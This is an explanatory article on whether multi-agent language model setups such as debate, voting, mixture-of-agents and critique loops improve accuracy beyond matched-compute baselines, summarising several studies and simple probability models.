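# Capability gains from AI models conversing with each other, and what oversight misses

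## What counts as a gain from exchange between models

In a multi-agent language model system, several copies of a language model, or several different models, read one another's output while they work on a task. They may compare answers, check each other's work for mistakes, or split up a large job. Developers build these systems because a group often scores higher than one model that answers once. Some developers also train a model on the transcripts, or have it practise against copies of itself, so that it performs better on its own.

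A higher group score does not by itself show that the conversation helped. A group uses more computing than one model, and a single model usually does better with ten attempts than with one. Separating the effect of conversation from the effect of extra computing matters for the cost of running such systems and for safety testing. If models achieve more together than any of them does alone, testing one model by itself will understate what the group can do.

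### The terms

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that turn the incoming tokens into a prediction of the next one. The *context* is the sequence of tokens the model takes in for each prediction. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that every model has a hard limit on the length of its context, called the context window. An *instance* is one running copy of a model with its own context. Two instances of the same model have the same weights, but nothing in one context reaches the other unless a program copies it.

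An *agent* is an instance that acts over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code runner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Agents can also hand tasks to other agents, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes this ability in its definition of an agent. An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its reasoning, messages and actions in a run.

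An *exchange* is any step in which one instance reads what another has written. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), a method for comparing groups of models with single models, draws the boundary using threads. A thread is a series of model calls that each read only the task and that thread's own earlier output. Exchange begins when a call reads another thread's output, even if it then ignores what it read. There is no exchange when five threads answer a question and an ordinary program counts the answers, but adding a sixth call that reads the five answers and writes a final one creates a minimal exchange. A model that reasons in a single thread involves no exchange, however many tokens it uses.

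Exchange takes four main forms. In *debate*, several instances answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise over several rounds. "Debate" here means this cooperative procedure. *MADA-RL* (2026) distinguishes it from debate in AI safety, where models argue against each other and a judge decides. In *critique*, one instance checks another's work and returns a verdict or comments. In *division of information or labour*, each agent holds evidence the others lack or does one part of the job. In *self-play*, a model improves during training by playing against copies of itself or setting problems for them.

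### Gains while the group runs and gains in the weights

Debate, critique and teamwork ordinarily don't change a model's weights, so once the group stops running, each instance is as capable as it was before. Training does change the weights, so every later copy has the improvement, even if it never interacts with another copy.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, measured both kinds of gain in the same model. They had three copies of a small model debate for two rounds, took the answer that most copies ended on, and sorted the responses by whether they agreed with it. They then trained the model to favour the majority's reasoning over the minority's. No step required knowing the correct answer. The accuracies below are for Llama-8B, a small older model, on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

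| Llama-8B on MATH | One instance alone | Three instances in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.9% | 32.8% |
| After training on debates | 46.0% | 59.7% |

In the first row, the group leads a single copy by about 10 points, but only while three copies are running. In the first column, training adds 23 points that a single copy keeps. Some of the gain from training came from learning to finish answers within the experiment's 256-token limit, although Samanta and colleagues report that improvements persisted without the limit.

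A *single-model evaluation*, in which one instance or agent works without reading the output of others, measures the left-hand column. It measures gains in the weights directly, but without an earlier score for comparison, it cannot show that they came from debate. The right-hand column requires a *group evaluation*, which scores several communicating agents as one system. Testing only the untrained model, alone, would give 22.9% and no direct measurement of the 32.8%.

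But it is unclear how much of that 10-point lead comes from the debating, because the group's score is a vote over three final answers, and voting itself affects the score.

### What a vote adds without any exchange

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so asking the same question several times produces different attempts. A *majority vote* takes the most common of several independent answers, even if it gets half the votes or fewer. Researchers call this self-consistency when one model gives all the answers.

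Take a question with two possible answers and nine answerers, each of whom has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the rest. The majority is right when at least five of the nine are. Adding the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right answers gives

$$\sum_{j=5}^{9}\binom{9}{j}(0.6)^j(0.4)^{9-j}\approx 0.251+0.251+0.161+0.060+0.010=0.733.$$

This group is right about 73% of the time, although no member is right more than 60% of the time and none has read anything another wrote. Three such members would be right 65% of the time as a group, and twenty-five would be right 85% of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the principle for human juries in 1785.

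When there are two options and each answerer is right less than half the time, voting lowers accuracy. If each is right 40% of the time, for example, a vote of nine is right only 27% of the time. For questions with more than two options, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that a large enough vote will very probably succeed as long as the correct answer is the single most likely one, even if its probability is well under a half.

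All this leans on independence, and real answers are far from independent. Suppose that half the time all nine answerers give one and the same answer, right 60% of the time, and that otherwise they answer independently as before. The vote is then right 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 73%, or about 67% of the time. If they always agreed, it would stay at 60%. A common shorthand for the loss is the effective group size,

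$$K_{\text{eff}}=\frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho},$$

where $K$ is the number of answers and $\rho$ the correlation between any two of them. The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for votes. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a correlation of 0.49 among repeated answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. At that value nine answers count for about 1.8 independent ones.

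The correlation arises even though no instance saw another's work, because the questions vary in difficulty for the model. Some are so easy that nearly every attempt succeeds, and others are so hard that nearly every attempt fails. Voting changes little in either case, so an average accuracy of 60% over a whole test is a poor guide to how much voting will add.

Mixing different models helps less than one might hope because models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found substantially more overlap among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the fifteen had the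 right answer on 98.4% of questions. Unlike voting, choosing the best model in advance requires knowing which one it is, but the result still shows that a group can output a wrong answer when one of its members has the right one.

### Why one quick answer is a poor comparison

Many reports of gains from multi-agent systems compare the group with one instance answering once. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic described a research tool in which a lead agent sends subagents to search in parallel. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the system outperformed a single agent running Claude Opus 4, a model since superseded, by 90.2% in the company's internal tests. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, had doubted that running several agents was worth the trouble, but wrote that Anthropic's description had changed his mind.

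According to the same account, multi-agent runs use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. Because the baseline is a chat, the ratio doesn't show how many tokens the single agent in the comparison used. The 90.2% gain therefore can't be divided into what the subagents contributed by reporting to each other and what extra searching would have contributed anyway. The tool may well be worth its price to a buyer, who cares about the total gain, but measuring the gain from exchange requires separating the two.

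Extra computation can account for all of an apparent gain from exchange. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), a study of small models, three agents debating for three rounds beat a single answer but not a vote over nine independent answers. Similarly, in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, 53 of 123 leads over one quick answer disappeared when the single model could answer repeatedly.

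### Splitting a gain into three parts

*PACE* supplies the bookkeeping. Write $v(n)$ for the accuracy of a vote over $n$ independent answers from one model, $K$ for the number of agents in the group, and $k$ for the number of independent answers that would use as many tokens as the group's whole run. Then

$$p_{\text{group}}-p_{\text{one}}=\underbrace{[v(K)-p_{\text{one}}]}_{\text{more samples}}+\underbrace{[v(k)-v(K)]}_{\text{more tokens}}+\underbrace{[p_{\text{group}}-v(k)]}_{\text{exchange effect}}.$$

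The first bracket is what the group would gain by voting without talking. The second is the further gain from using the conversation's tokens for more independent answers instead. The rest is the *exchange effect*, the gain over non-communicating samples at a *matched budget*, meaning that both sides may use the same amount of a stated resource.

The number $k$ is larger than it first appears, because agents in a debate must read as well as write. If each agent, from the second round on, rereads its prompt and the latest message from every peer, a debate of $K$ agents over $T$ rounds costs as much as

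$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$$

independent answers, where $r$ is the share of one answer's total tokens that the model writes rather than reads.

In an example with invented numbers, five agents debate for three rounds. The prompt is 900 tokens and each answer is 300, so one independent answer uses 1,200 tokens and $r$ is 0.25. The fifteen answers in the debate use 18,000 tokens. In each of the last two rounds, each agent also reads four 300-token messages, which adds 12,000 tokens in all. The total of 30,000 is enough for 25 independent answers.

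| Procedure (all figures invented) | Tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One quick answer | 1,200 | 60% |
| Vote over 5 independent answers | 6,000 | 68% |
| Vote over 25 independent answers | 30,000 | 72% |
| Debate, 5 agents, 3 rounds | 30,000 | 74% |

The debate leads the quick answer by 14 points. Eight of those points come from having five answers instead of one, four from the extra tokens, and two from exchange. If the debate had scored 70%, it would still lead the quick answer by 10 points, but the exchange effect would be minus two, meaning the agents would have done better answering separately.

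The identity holds for any scores because the middle terms cancel, so it is not evidence about causes. Measuring a small remainder also requires a large test. With 250 questions, the standard error of a score near 72% is almost 3 points, so a two-point exchange effect could easily be chance. Voting is also only one way to use 30,000 tokens without exchange. One long chain of reasoning might score higher, in which case the two points overstate how much the debate improves on the best a model can do without it.

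### Which baseline supports which claim

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists six resources that can differ between a group of models and a single model: reasoning tokens, total tokens, money, elapsed time, the number of independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Researchers can rarely match the two on all six, so they should declare which ones they will compare before they look at the results.

A one-way comparison is then enough. **A gain may be credited to exchange only against a baseline that used at least as much of every declared resource.** A gain can be ruled out only if the baseline used no more of any resource and scored at least as well. If the baseline used less and lost, the question stays open, because a larger budget might have closed the gap. In the invented example, the debate's two-point lead over the vote over 25 answers can be credited to exchange, unless it is due to chance.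 A researcher who had run only the vote over five answers could not credit any of the six-point difference to exchange.

In Choi and colleagues' debates, five agents first answer independently, then read one another's answers and revise. The baseline is a vote that counts only the first answers, so it needs no model computation beyond what the debate already uses. Whenever this vote equals or beats the finished debate, the revision rounds produced no gain.

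Whether debate counts as a gain can depend on which resource is measured. *MADIAVE* (2025) tested debate on inferring product attributes that a listing does not state, using the older model GPT-4o. At ten model calls each, debate between two agents scored 87.91%, a majority vote 86.69% and a single answer 85.68%. Debate's 1.2-point lead over the vote counts as a gain if the measure is calls, but not if it is tokens, because a debating agent also reads its partner's messages and so uses more tokens per call. When the ten calls were spread over three, four or five agents, debate scored 86.77%, 85.22% and 86.15%, so the advantage over the vote was almost entirely limited to the two-agent arrangement.

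A team of models can fail to outperform a single agent even when the budget favours the team. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared the two first with equal total model calls, then with equal attempts at the task. The second comparison gave the team two to three times as much computation, but both scored 73.9%.

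## Debate: what rounds of discussion add beyond a vote

A debate begins with several agents answering independently, and a majority vote needs only those first answers. Any advantage over a vote must therefore come from the later rounds. Those rounds change many answers, some from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. In most experiments so far, a vote has done about as well as the finished debate, or better.

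### How a debate runs

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) set out the usual procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In round one, each agent answers the question alone. In round two, a program gives each agent the question again, along with its own last response and the other agents' responses, including their reasoning. Each agent then writes a new response that keeps or changes its answer. Later rounds repeat this with the newest responses, and after the last round the program takes a majority vote.

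Debate prompts are simple. The one Choi and colleagues used presents the peers' responses as recent opinions and instructs the agent to treat them as "additional advice" when revising its own. It includes no instruction to look for mistakes and no guidance on which peer to trust.

Du and colleagues tested debate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, and reported gains on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. Early papers also reported that debate beat majority voting, but that result has been harder to reproduce. According to *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), Huang and colleagues repeated the original setup in 2024, with three agents and two rounds. Debate did no better than a vote over the same number of answers on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

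*Mixture-of-agents*, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, arranges the exchange in layers. In the first layer, several model instances called proposers each write a solution. In each middle layer, the proposers read all the solutions from the previous layer and write improved ones. In the last layer, a single instance called the aggregator reads the latest solutions and writes the final answer, so there is no vote. With four layers and five proposers in each layer before the last, the proposers write fifteen responses in total. A proposer sees only the previous layer, so its context doesn't grow as layers are added, unlike a debater's context, which includes the earlier rounds.

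### What a debate costs

Models in a debate use much of their token total to read each other's messages. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, $k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)r$, three agents ($K=3$) debating for three rounds ($T=3$) use as many tokens as $9+9.6=18.6$ single answers when the model writes four fifths of each answer's tokens ($r=0.8$). If the question takes 100 tokens and each response 400, the nine responses use 4,500 tokens, counting the question each time, and reading the peers' messages uses another 4,800. A vote over nine answers would require the models to write as many tokens as this debate but would use only about half as many in total.

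If every prompt repeats the messages from all earlier rounds, not just the latest, the amount of text the models read grows with the square of the number of rounds, and the same debate takes as much compute as 30.6 answers.

### Debate against a vote

Choi and colleagues compared five-agent debates with a vote over the agents' first answers. They used seven tests, which covered arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and judging which of two texts was more helpful or less harmful.

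| Average accuracy over seven tests | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote over the five first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Qwen and Llama both scored about three percentage points lower after two rounds of debate than with a vote, and longer debates lowered their scores further. Qwen's whole deficit comes from 100 arithmetic problems, on which voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and debate 73.4%. But Llama's deficit is more general, and is still about 2.5 points without the arithmetic problems.

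The larger models tested gave similar results. With Qwen2.5-32B, a vote scored 94.3% on GSM8K and a two-round debate scored 94.0%, compared with 75.7% for a single answer. With three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within about a point of the vote on each of four tests.

Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may have come from how researchers extracted the models' answers. A program has to find the final answer in each response, and it marks a correct response wrong if it picks out the wrong number. When Choi and colleagues scored GSM8K with Du and colleagues' extraction rules, debate reached 75.3% accuracy and voting reached 67.0%. When they told the models to put the final answer in a fixed format, debate reached 88.7% and voting reached 94.0%.

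In September 2026, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng extended the comparison in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* to 23 models with downloadable weights, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, writing nine responses in total. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each test had 100 questions.

| Average over 23 models | One answer | Debate | Vote over 9 |
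|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Where the models had room to improve, debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points. It tied with a vote among nine independent answers on three tests and lost to it on CommonsenseQA, even though debate used 3.4 times as many tokens, about as many as 31 independent answers would use.

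Nearly all of the benefit of discussion came from the first exchange. In ten teams of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% in the opening vote (round one) to 87.2% after the first exchange (round two), then stayed flat through round five. But a vote over more answers achieves a similar gain without any discussion.

A technical fault had made debate look worse than it was. Models that reason at length can fill the context window with their transcript, leaving no room for a final answer, and the scoring program marks the missing answer wrong. In one of the researchers' comparisons, debate trailed the vote by 1.8 points. The gap shrank to 0.06 points after they reran the affected debates with a larger window. Older reports of failed debates deserve some suspicion for the same reason.

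### A contrary result

In May 2026, Wunderlich and colleagues reported the opposite ordering. They ran Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and varied the number of agents, rounds, proposers and layers. The table gives the best score each method reached within about 20 times the computation of one answer.

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
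| One answer | – | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 answers | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

The researchers estimate the uncertainty on each score at about 3 points either way, so debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote could easily be chance. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is stronger evidence but also falls within that range. Each score is also the best of several configurations tested on the same questions, which favours methods with more settings to try. Still, mixture-of-agents did well across many configurations and on a second benchmark, and voting had levelled off by about ten answers, so a larger vote might not have caught up.

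Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's November 2026 audit combines this result with those of eight other published studies, covering 516 configurations of multi-agent systems, including debate. Compared with sampled or budget-matched baselines, the groups scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not beat the baseline in 74% of comparisons. The average was negative in all eight studies with such a baseline. The ninth, by Wunderlich and colleagues, had no such baseline and averaged a gain of 2.0 points.

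The audit is not a fair sample of the field, as its author acknowledges, because six of its nine studies began as sceptical checks. But the papers that introduce new methods are slanted the other way. One of the nine reported that its method beat its baselines by 8.9 points, and a later audit found the same method 2.4 points behind.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new experiment, in which five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds. Debate scored 56.7% using 19,571 tokens per question, while a vote over sixteen answers scored 58.1% using 13,982. Debate trailed by 1.5 points, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points behind to 3.5 ahead, so the experiment rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one. Mixture-of-agents trailed voting by 7.2 points, well beyond what chance would explain.

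A placebo condition replaced each peer's message with one about a different question. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 56.7% with the real messages to 55.0% with the irrelevant ones. For this model, little of the effect of the later rounds depended on what the peers had said about the question.

### What each study held equal

These experiments disagree less than their headlines suggest, because they gave the vote different budgets.

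| Study | Models | What the vote and the debate shared | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 7–8 billion parameters | The same five first answers | −3.1 points |
| *Beyond Symmetric Agents* | 0.6–109 billion | Number of responses written | −0.4 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | 70 billion | Roughly, estimated running time | +1.3 |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | 8 billion | Total tokens | −1.5 |

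Debate looks more efficient when measured by running time than by token count. A model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Wunderlich and colleagues' formulas imply that, on the hardware they assumed, writing a token takes about twelve times as long as reading one. By that measure, the debate that uses as many tokens as 18.6 answers takes only about as long as ten. A developer who pays mainly for writing could therefore reasonably prefer a debate that a researcher counting tokens would reject. The formulas leave out delays such as waiting for every agent to finish a round. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports timings from real runs, in which debates took 1.6 times as long as votes with the same number of written responses.

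Differences in budget can't explain everything. Choi and colleagues' vote used only part of the debate's own computation, the smallest budget of any method, and still won. Mixture-of-agents was the best method with the 70-billion-parameter model but the worst with the 8-billion one. Those two experiments also differed in the number of layers and in what they held equal across methods, so neither isolates the cause. A small model may simply be bad at merging other agents' solutions.

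The advantage of groups also depends on how long the models can reason. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, groups led by 7.7 points when reasoning stopped at 100 tokens but trailed by 1.2 to 3.5 points when it could run to 500 or more. A group can get around a limit that stops each member from thinking, but this no longer helps once the limit is lifted. Wunderlich and colleagues found a lead of 1 to 3 points, but they tested only models without built-in reasoning. That lead may not carry over to current frontier models, which reason for many thousands of tokens before they answer.

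### Why discussion can leave accuracy where it was

Choi and colleagues offer a theorem as an explanation. They model an agent's opinion as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random. When it reads a peer's answer, it adds a ball of that colour.

Suppose an urn holds three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent's belief in the right answer is 60%. Its peer has the same belief and gives one answer. There is a 60% chance that the answer is right, which raises the agent's belief to 4/6, and a 40% chance that it is wrong, which lowers the belief to 3/6. The expected belief afterwards is

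$$0.6\times\tfrac{4}{6}+0.4\times\tfrac{3}{6}=0.6,$$

exactly where it started. More generally, if the urn holds $S$ balls, a share $p$ of them for the right answer, and the agent reads $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{new belief}]=\frac{Sp+np}{S+n}=p.$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value always equals its current value. Any particular debate can move belief towards the truth or away from it, but on average the rounds leave belief unchanged.

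The theorem requires an agent's peers to hold, on average, the same belief as the agent itself, which is true of identical agents who all read one another. It also requires agents to update by counting answers, so a correct answer with a flawless proof counts as much as a wrong answer with an early mistake. The result depends mostly on this second assumption, since agents that can't tell good arguments from bad ones wouldn't be expected to benefit from arguing. The theorem is useful because it replaces the vague question of whether debate works with one that an experiment can answer, which is whether models identify correct arguments any better than counting answers does.

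Debate can make a group's vote less accurate even when the average agent's accuracy stays the same. If nine agents are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, their majority vote is right 73% of the time. If discussion brings them all to the same answer without making any of them more accurate, their vote is right only 60% of the time. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's logs contain this kind of convergence. The five agents were unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

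Identical agents are also limited in what they can tell each other. If they all start from the same prompt, their messages contain no evidence about the answer that wasn't already in the prompt. A model might still benefit from reading another attempt, since it can't work out everything the prompt implies in one pass, but the messages are then one of several ways to give it extra thinking. When each agent holds different evidence, as in hidden-profile tasks, messages can give the other agents new evidence.

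### When repairs outnumber losses

A second model, from Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, lets correct answers have an advantage. In each round a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability $a$, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of agents is right, the share changes by

$$(1-p)\,a-p\,b,$$

which is positive below the threshold $p^*=a/(a+b)$ and negative above it.

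Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30% of wrong agents and misleads 10% of right ones. Discussion then raises accuracy that starts below a threshold of 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and lowers accuracy that starts above it. Agents who start at 60% accuracy rise to 66% after one round and 69.6% after two. Agents who start at 90% fall to 84% and then 80.4%, because so few of them are wrong that more are misled than corrected, even though a wrong agent is three times as likely to be corrected as a right one is to be misled.

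The martingale model can be described in the same terms. Suppose each agent copies a random peer with probability $w$ and otherwise keeps its own answer. Then a wrong agent becomes right with probability $wp$, a right agent becomes wrong with probability $w(1-p)$, and the two flows cancel at every starting accuracy. So the models differ in whether right answers spread only because they are common or also because they are right.

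Choi and colleagues' results only partly fit the martingale model, which predicts that average accuracy will stay the same from round to round. The average Qwen agent stayed at 80% for five rounds on the medical questions, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. A larger drop seems to occur before the first recorded round. A single Qwen agent solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems, but the average debater solved only 54.0% in round 1, which in their numbering comes after the first exchange.

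*Beyond Symmetric Agents* found the opposite drift. Agents made helpful changes of answer in 7.6% of cases (a case is one agent on one problem) and harmful changes in 4.0%. The models were therefore somewhat better than a tally, but debate still failed to beat nine votes.

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) measured both rates for three small models. Ten copies of a model debated for three rounds on GSM-Hard, which is GSM8K with larger, stranger numbers, and on MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult MMLU subjects. In the self-correction control, each copy got the same invitation to revise but saw only its own previous answer, and the ten then voted. The thresholds in the table follow from the two measured rates.

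| | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Threshold | One answer | Debate | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% |
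| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% |

The threshold model correctly predicts whether debate beats a single answer in all six rows. Debate does better where the starting accuracy is below the threshold and worse where it is above. This is a weak test, since the rates come from the same debates and the debate scores are votes. The last column matters more for choosing a method. Self-correction scored higher than debate in every row, though for Llama the difference could be chance, and debate used two to three times as many tokens. A starting accuracy below the threshold means that discussion will improve on the agents' initial answers, but not that it will beat other methods.

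Bertalanič and Fortuna also ran a version of the placebo, giving agents their peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Qwen scored 63.2% on GSM-Hard with the irrelevant reasoning and 58.8% with relevant reasoning. They caution that the unrelated solutions may have taught the model some useful arithmetic steps.

The rates vary with the question as well as the model. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) compared a vote over three answers with a debate between two agents and a moderator, allowing each method up to 960 written tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B on 300 questions that require combining several facts, debate was right on 47 where the vote was wrong, and wrong on 37 where the vote was right. All of the net benefit came from the 74 questions on which the three answers differed from one another, where debate corrected the vote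 on 16 and got 2 wrong that the vote had right. On questions where the three answers agreed, debate corrected 17 and got 18 wrong that the vote had right.

That pattern suggests debating only when the first answers disagree, which takes less compute than always debating. This policy raised accuracy over the best single method by 1.3 points with Llama and 1.7 with Ministral, gains small enough to be due to chance. It cannot correct a unanimous wrong answer, and such answers accounted for 17 of the 47 cases in which debate helped.

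Debate does not help every model that starts with low accuracy. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, found that debate harmed weak models such as Llama 3.1 8B, helped middling ones, and added little to strong ones, for which a vote over three answers did as well or slightly better. The threshold model with fixed rates would have predicted the largest gains for the weakest models because they are wrong more often, but they are also worse at recognising a correction.

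This makes it risky to extrapolate to frontier systems. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's data, three models of nearly the same size lost right answers at rates from 7% to 70% on the same test. A frontier model starts from a higher accuracy, which leaves less to repair, but it may also be much harder to talk out of a correct answer, which would raise the threshold. Experiments on small models can show that discussion sometimes destroys right answers and that a fair baseline can erase an apparent gain, but these experiments don't establish the two rates for a model released this autumn. Standard tests may not either, because a model that already gets nearly everything right leaves debate little to improve.

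### Mixing different models

Identical agents tend to make the same mistakes. Having different models debate is an obvious remedy, but in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* it scored slightly lower than voting. The paper tested 80 teams of three different models, comparing three rounds of debate by each team with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models. The debates averaged 88.4% and the votes 89.4%, and the gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions.

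Mixed teams, made up of different models, overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical agents. Some mixed teams of weak and middling models also beat their own best member by 10 points or more after debate. But voting over the same models' answers beat that member by a wider margin, so the benefit came from using different models and didn't require debate. In teams of five agents that included four different models, debate matched voting. In one such arrangement on MMLU, debate beat voting by 2.8 points, its only significant win among the mixed teams.

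Adding weaker members can make a group perform worse when the agents read one another's answers. Wunderlich and colleagues' mixture-of-agents scored 70.1% with three large proposers in two layers, but 67.5% with two small proposers added and four layers. Every later layer received the small models' mistakes as part of its input.

Giving copies of one model different personalities is an easier substitute, but it mostly fails. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, assigning personas lowered accuracy on most tests. Accuracy fell most when the three personas were nearly alike, so clashing styles can't be the cause. The loss was smaller in stronger models. Choi and colleagues had partial success with roles suited to the task. On the medical questions, a team that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% after two rounds of debate and 82.4% by voting. But on GSM8K, a similar team, ranging from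 a mathematician to a lawyer, scored 80.3% by debate and 93.7% by voting.

### Tilting the discussion towards right answers

If right and wrong answers spread equally well in a debate, it should improve when something favours the right ones. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by using the answer key to freeze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, Qwen's average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary debate and 76.9% for the vote.

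That figure overstates the benefit of debate. On a question with two options, an agent guessing at random each round would soon land on the right answer and stay there without having learned anything. The experiment does support the theorem's diagnosis, since stopping the losses was enough to take debate from behind the vote to six points ahead of it.

Without an answer key, the debate needs some other signal of correctness. Choi and colleagues used the majority answer. In one variant, agents kept any answer that matched the previous round's majority. In another, each agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Two-round debates of both kinds averaged 76.3%, three points better than ordinary debate but still slightly below the majority vote that supplied the signal.

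Other designs try to add a signal that a vote lacks. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) proposes replacing equal debaters with a leader and supporters, which breaks the theorem's assumption that information flows equally among the agents. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) gives agents a memory of earlier experience and weights each message by its estimated reliability. This method had higher average accuracy than a vote over nine answers on all three models tested. Both methods made the same number of model calls, since the debate also produced nine responses. The result is promising for the design as a whole, but it is unclear how much of the lead came from the exchange, because the debate also used more tokens for reading and had a memory that the vote lacked.

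A reliable check from outside the discussion would improve its results most. If agents correct 30% of wrong answers and lose 10% of right ones, discussion raises accuracy only when their initial accuracy is below 75%. A checker that allowed every good change but blocked nine out of ten bad ones would cut the loss rate to 1% and raise that threshold to 97%.

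## Critique: one model checks another's work

In a critique loop, a *critic* checks a model's answers. The critic may be another copy of that model or a different one. How much the loop helps depends most on how many wrong answers the critic accepts.

### How the loop runs

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) describes a typical verification-and-refinement loop for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a school contest in which every answer must be a full proof. The same model is used for every role, with different prompts.

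1. The generator writes a proof. Its prompt warns that a correct final answer reached by flawed reasoning counts as a failure.
2. The generator rereads its draft and improves it.
3. The critic goes through the proof step by step and writes a bug report. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
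4. In an optional step, the model reviews the report and deletes mistaken complaints.
5. The generator revises the proof, and the loop returns to step 3.
6. The program accepts a proof that passes five checks out of five, and gives up on one that keeps showing serious faults.

Other systems have different rules for when to stop. DeepSeekMath-V2, a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, can require 64 checks that find no errors. QED, an open-source proof system, has an agent that reads the failed checks and decides whether to repair the proof, change the plan or start again. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind research workbench that marks the passages where its reviewers are stuck and leaves them for a human mathematician.

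A critic's output has three uses. A program can use the verdicts to choose among finished answers, though the result is never better than the best candidate. The generator can use the comments to revise, which may produce an answer that was not among the candidates. A developer can also use the critic's scores as a reward in training, which builds the gain into the model's weights.

### When checking is easier than solving

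All three uses assume that a model can recognise a good answer more reliably than it can produce one. This is true of Sudoku, where solving a puzzle takes a search but checking the solution takes only one look at each row, column and box. The assumption is mostly false for questions about obscure facts, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across 37 open models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Critics helped most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics, and less on common sense, social science and specialised scientific knowledge.

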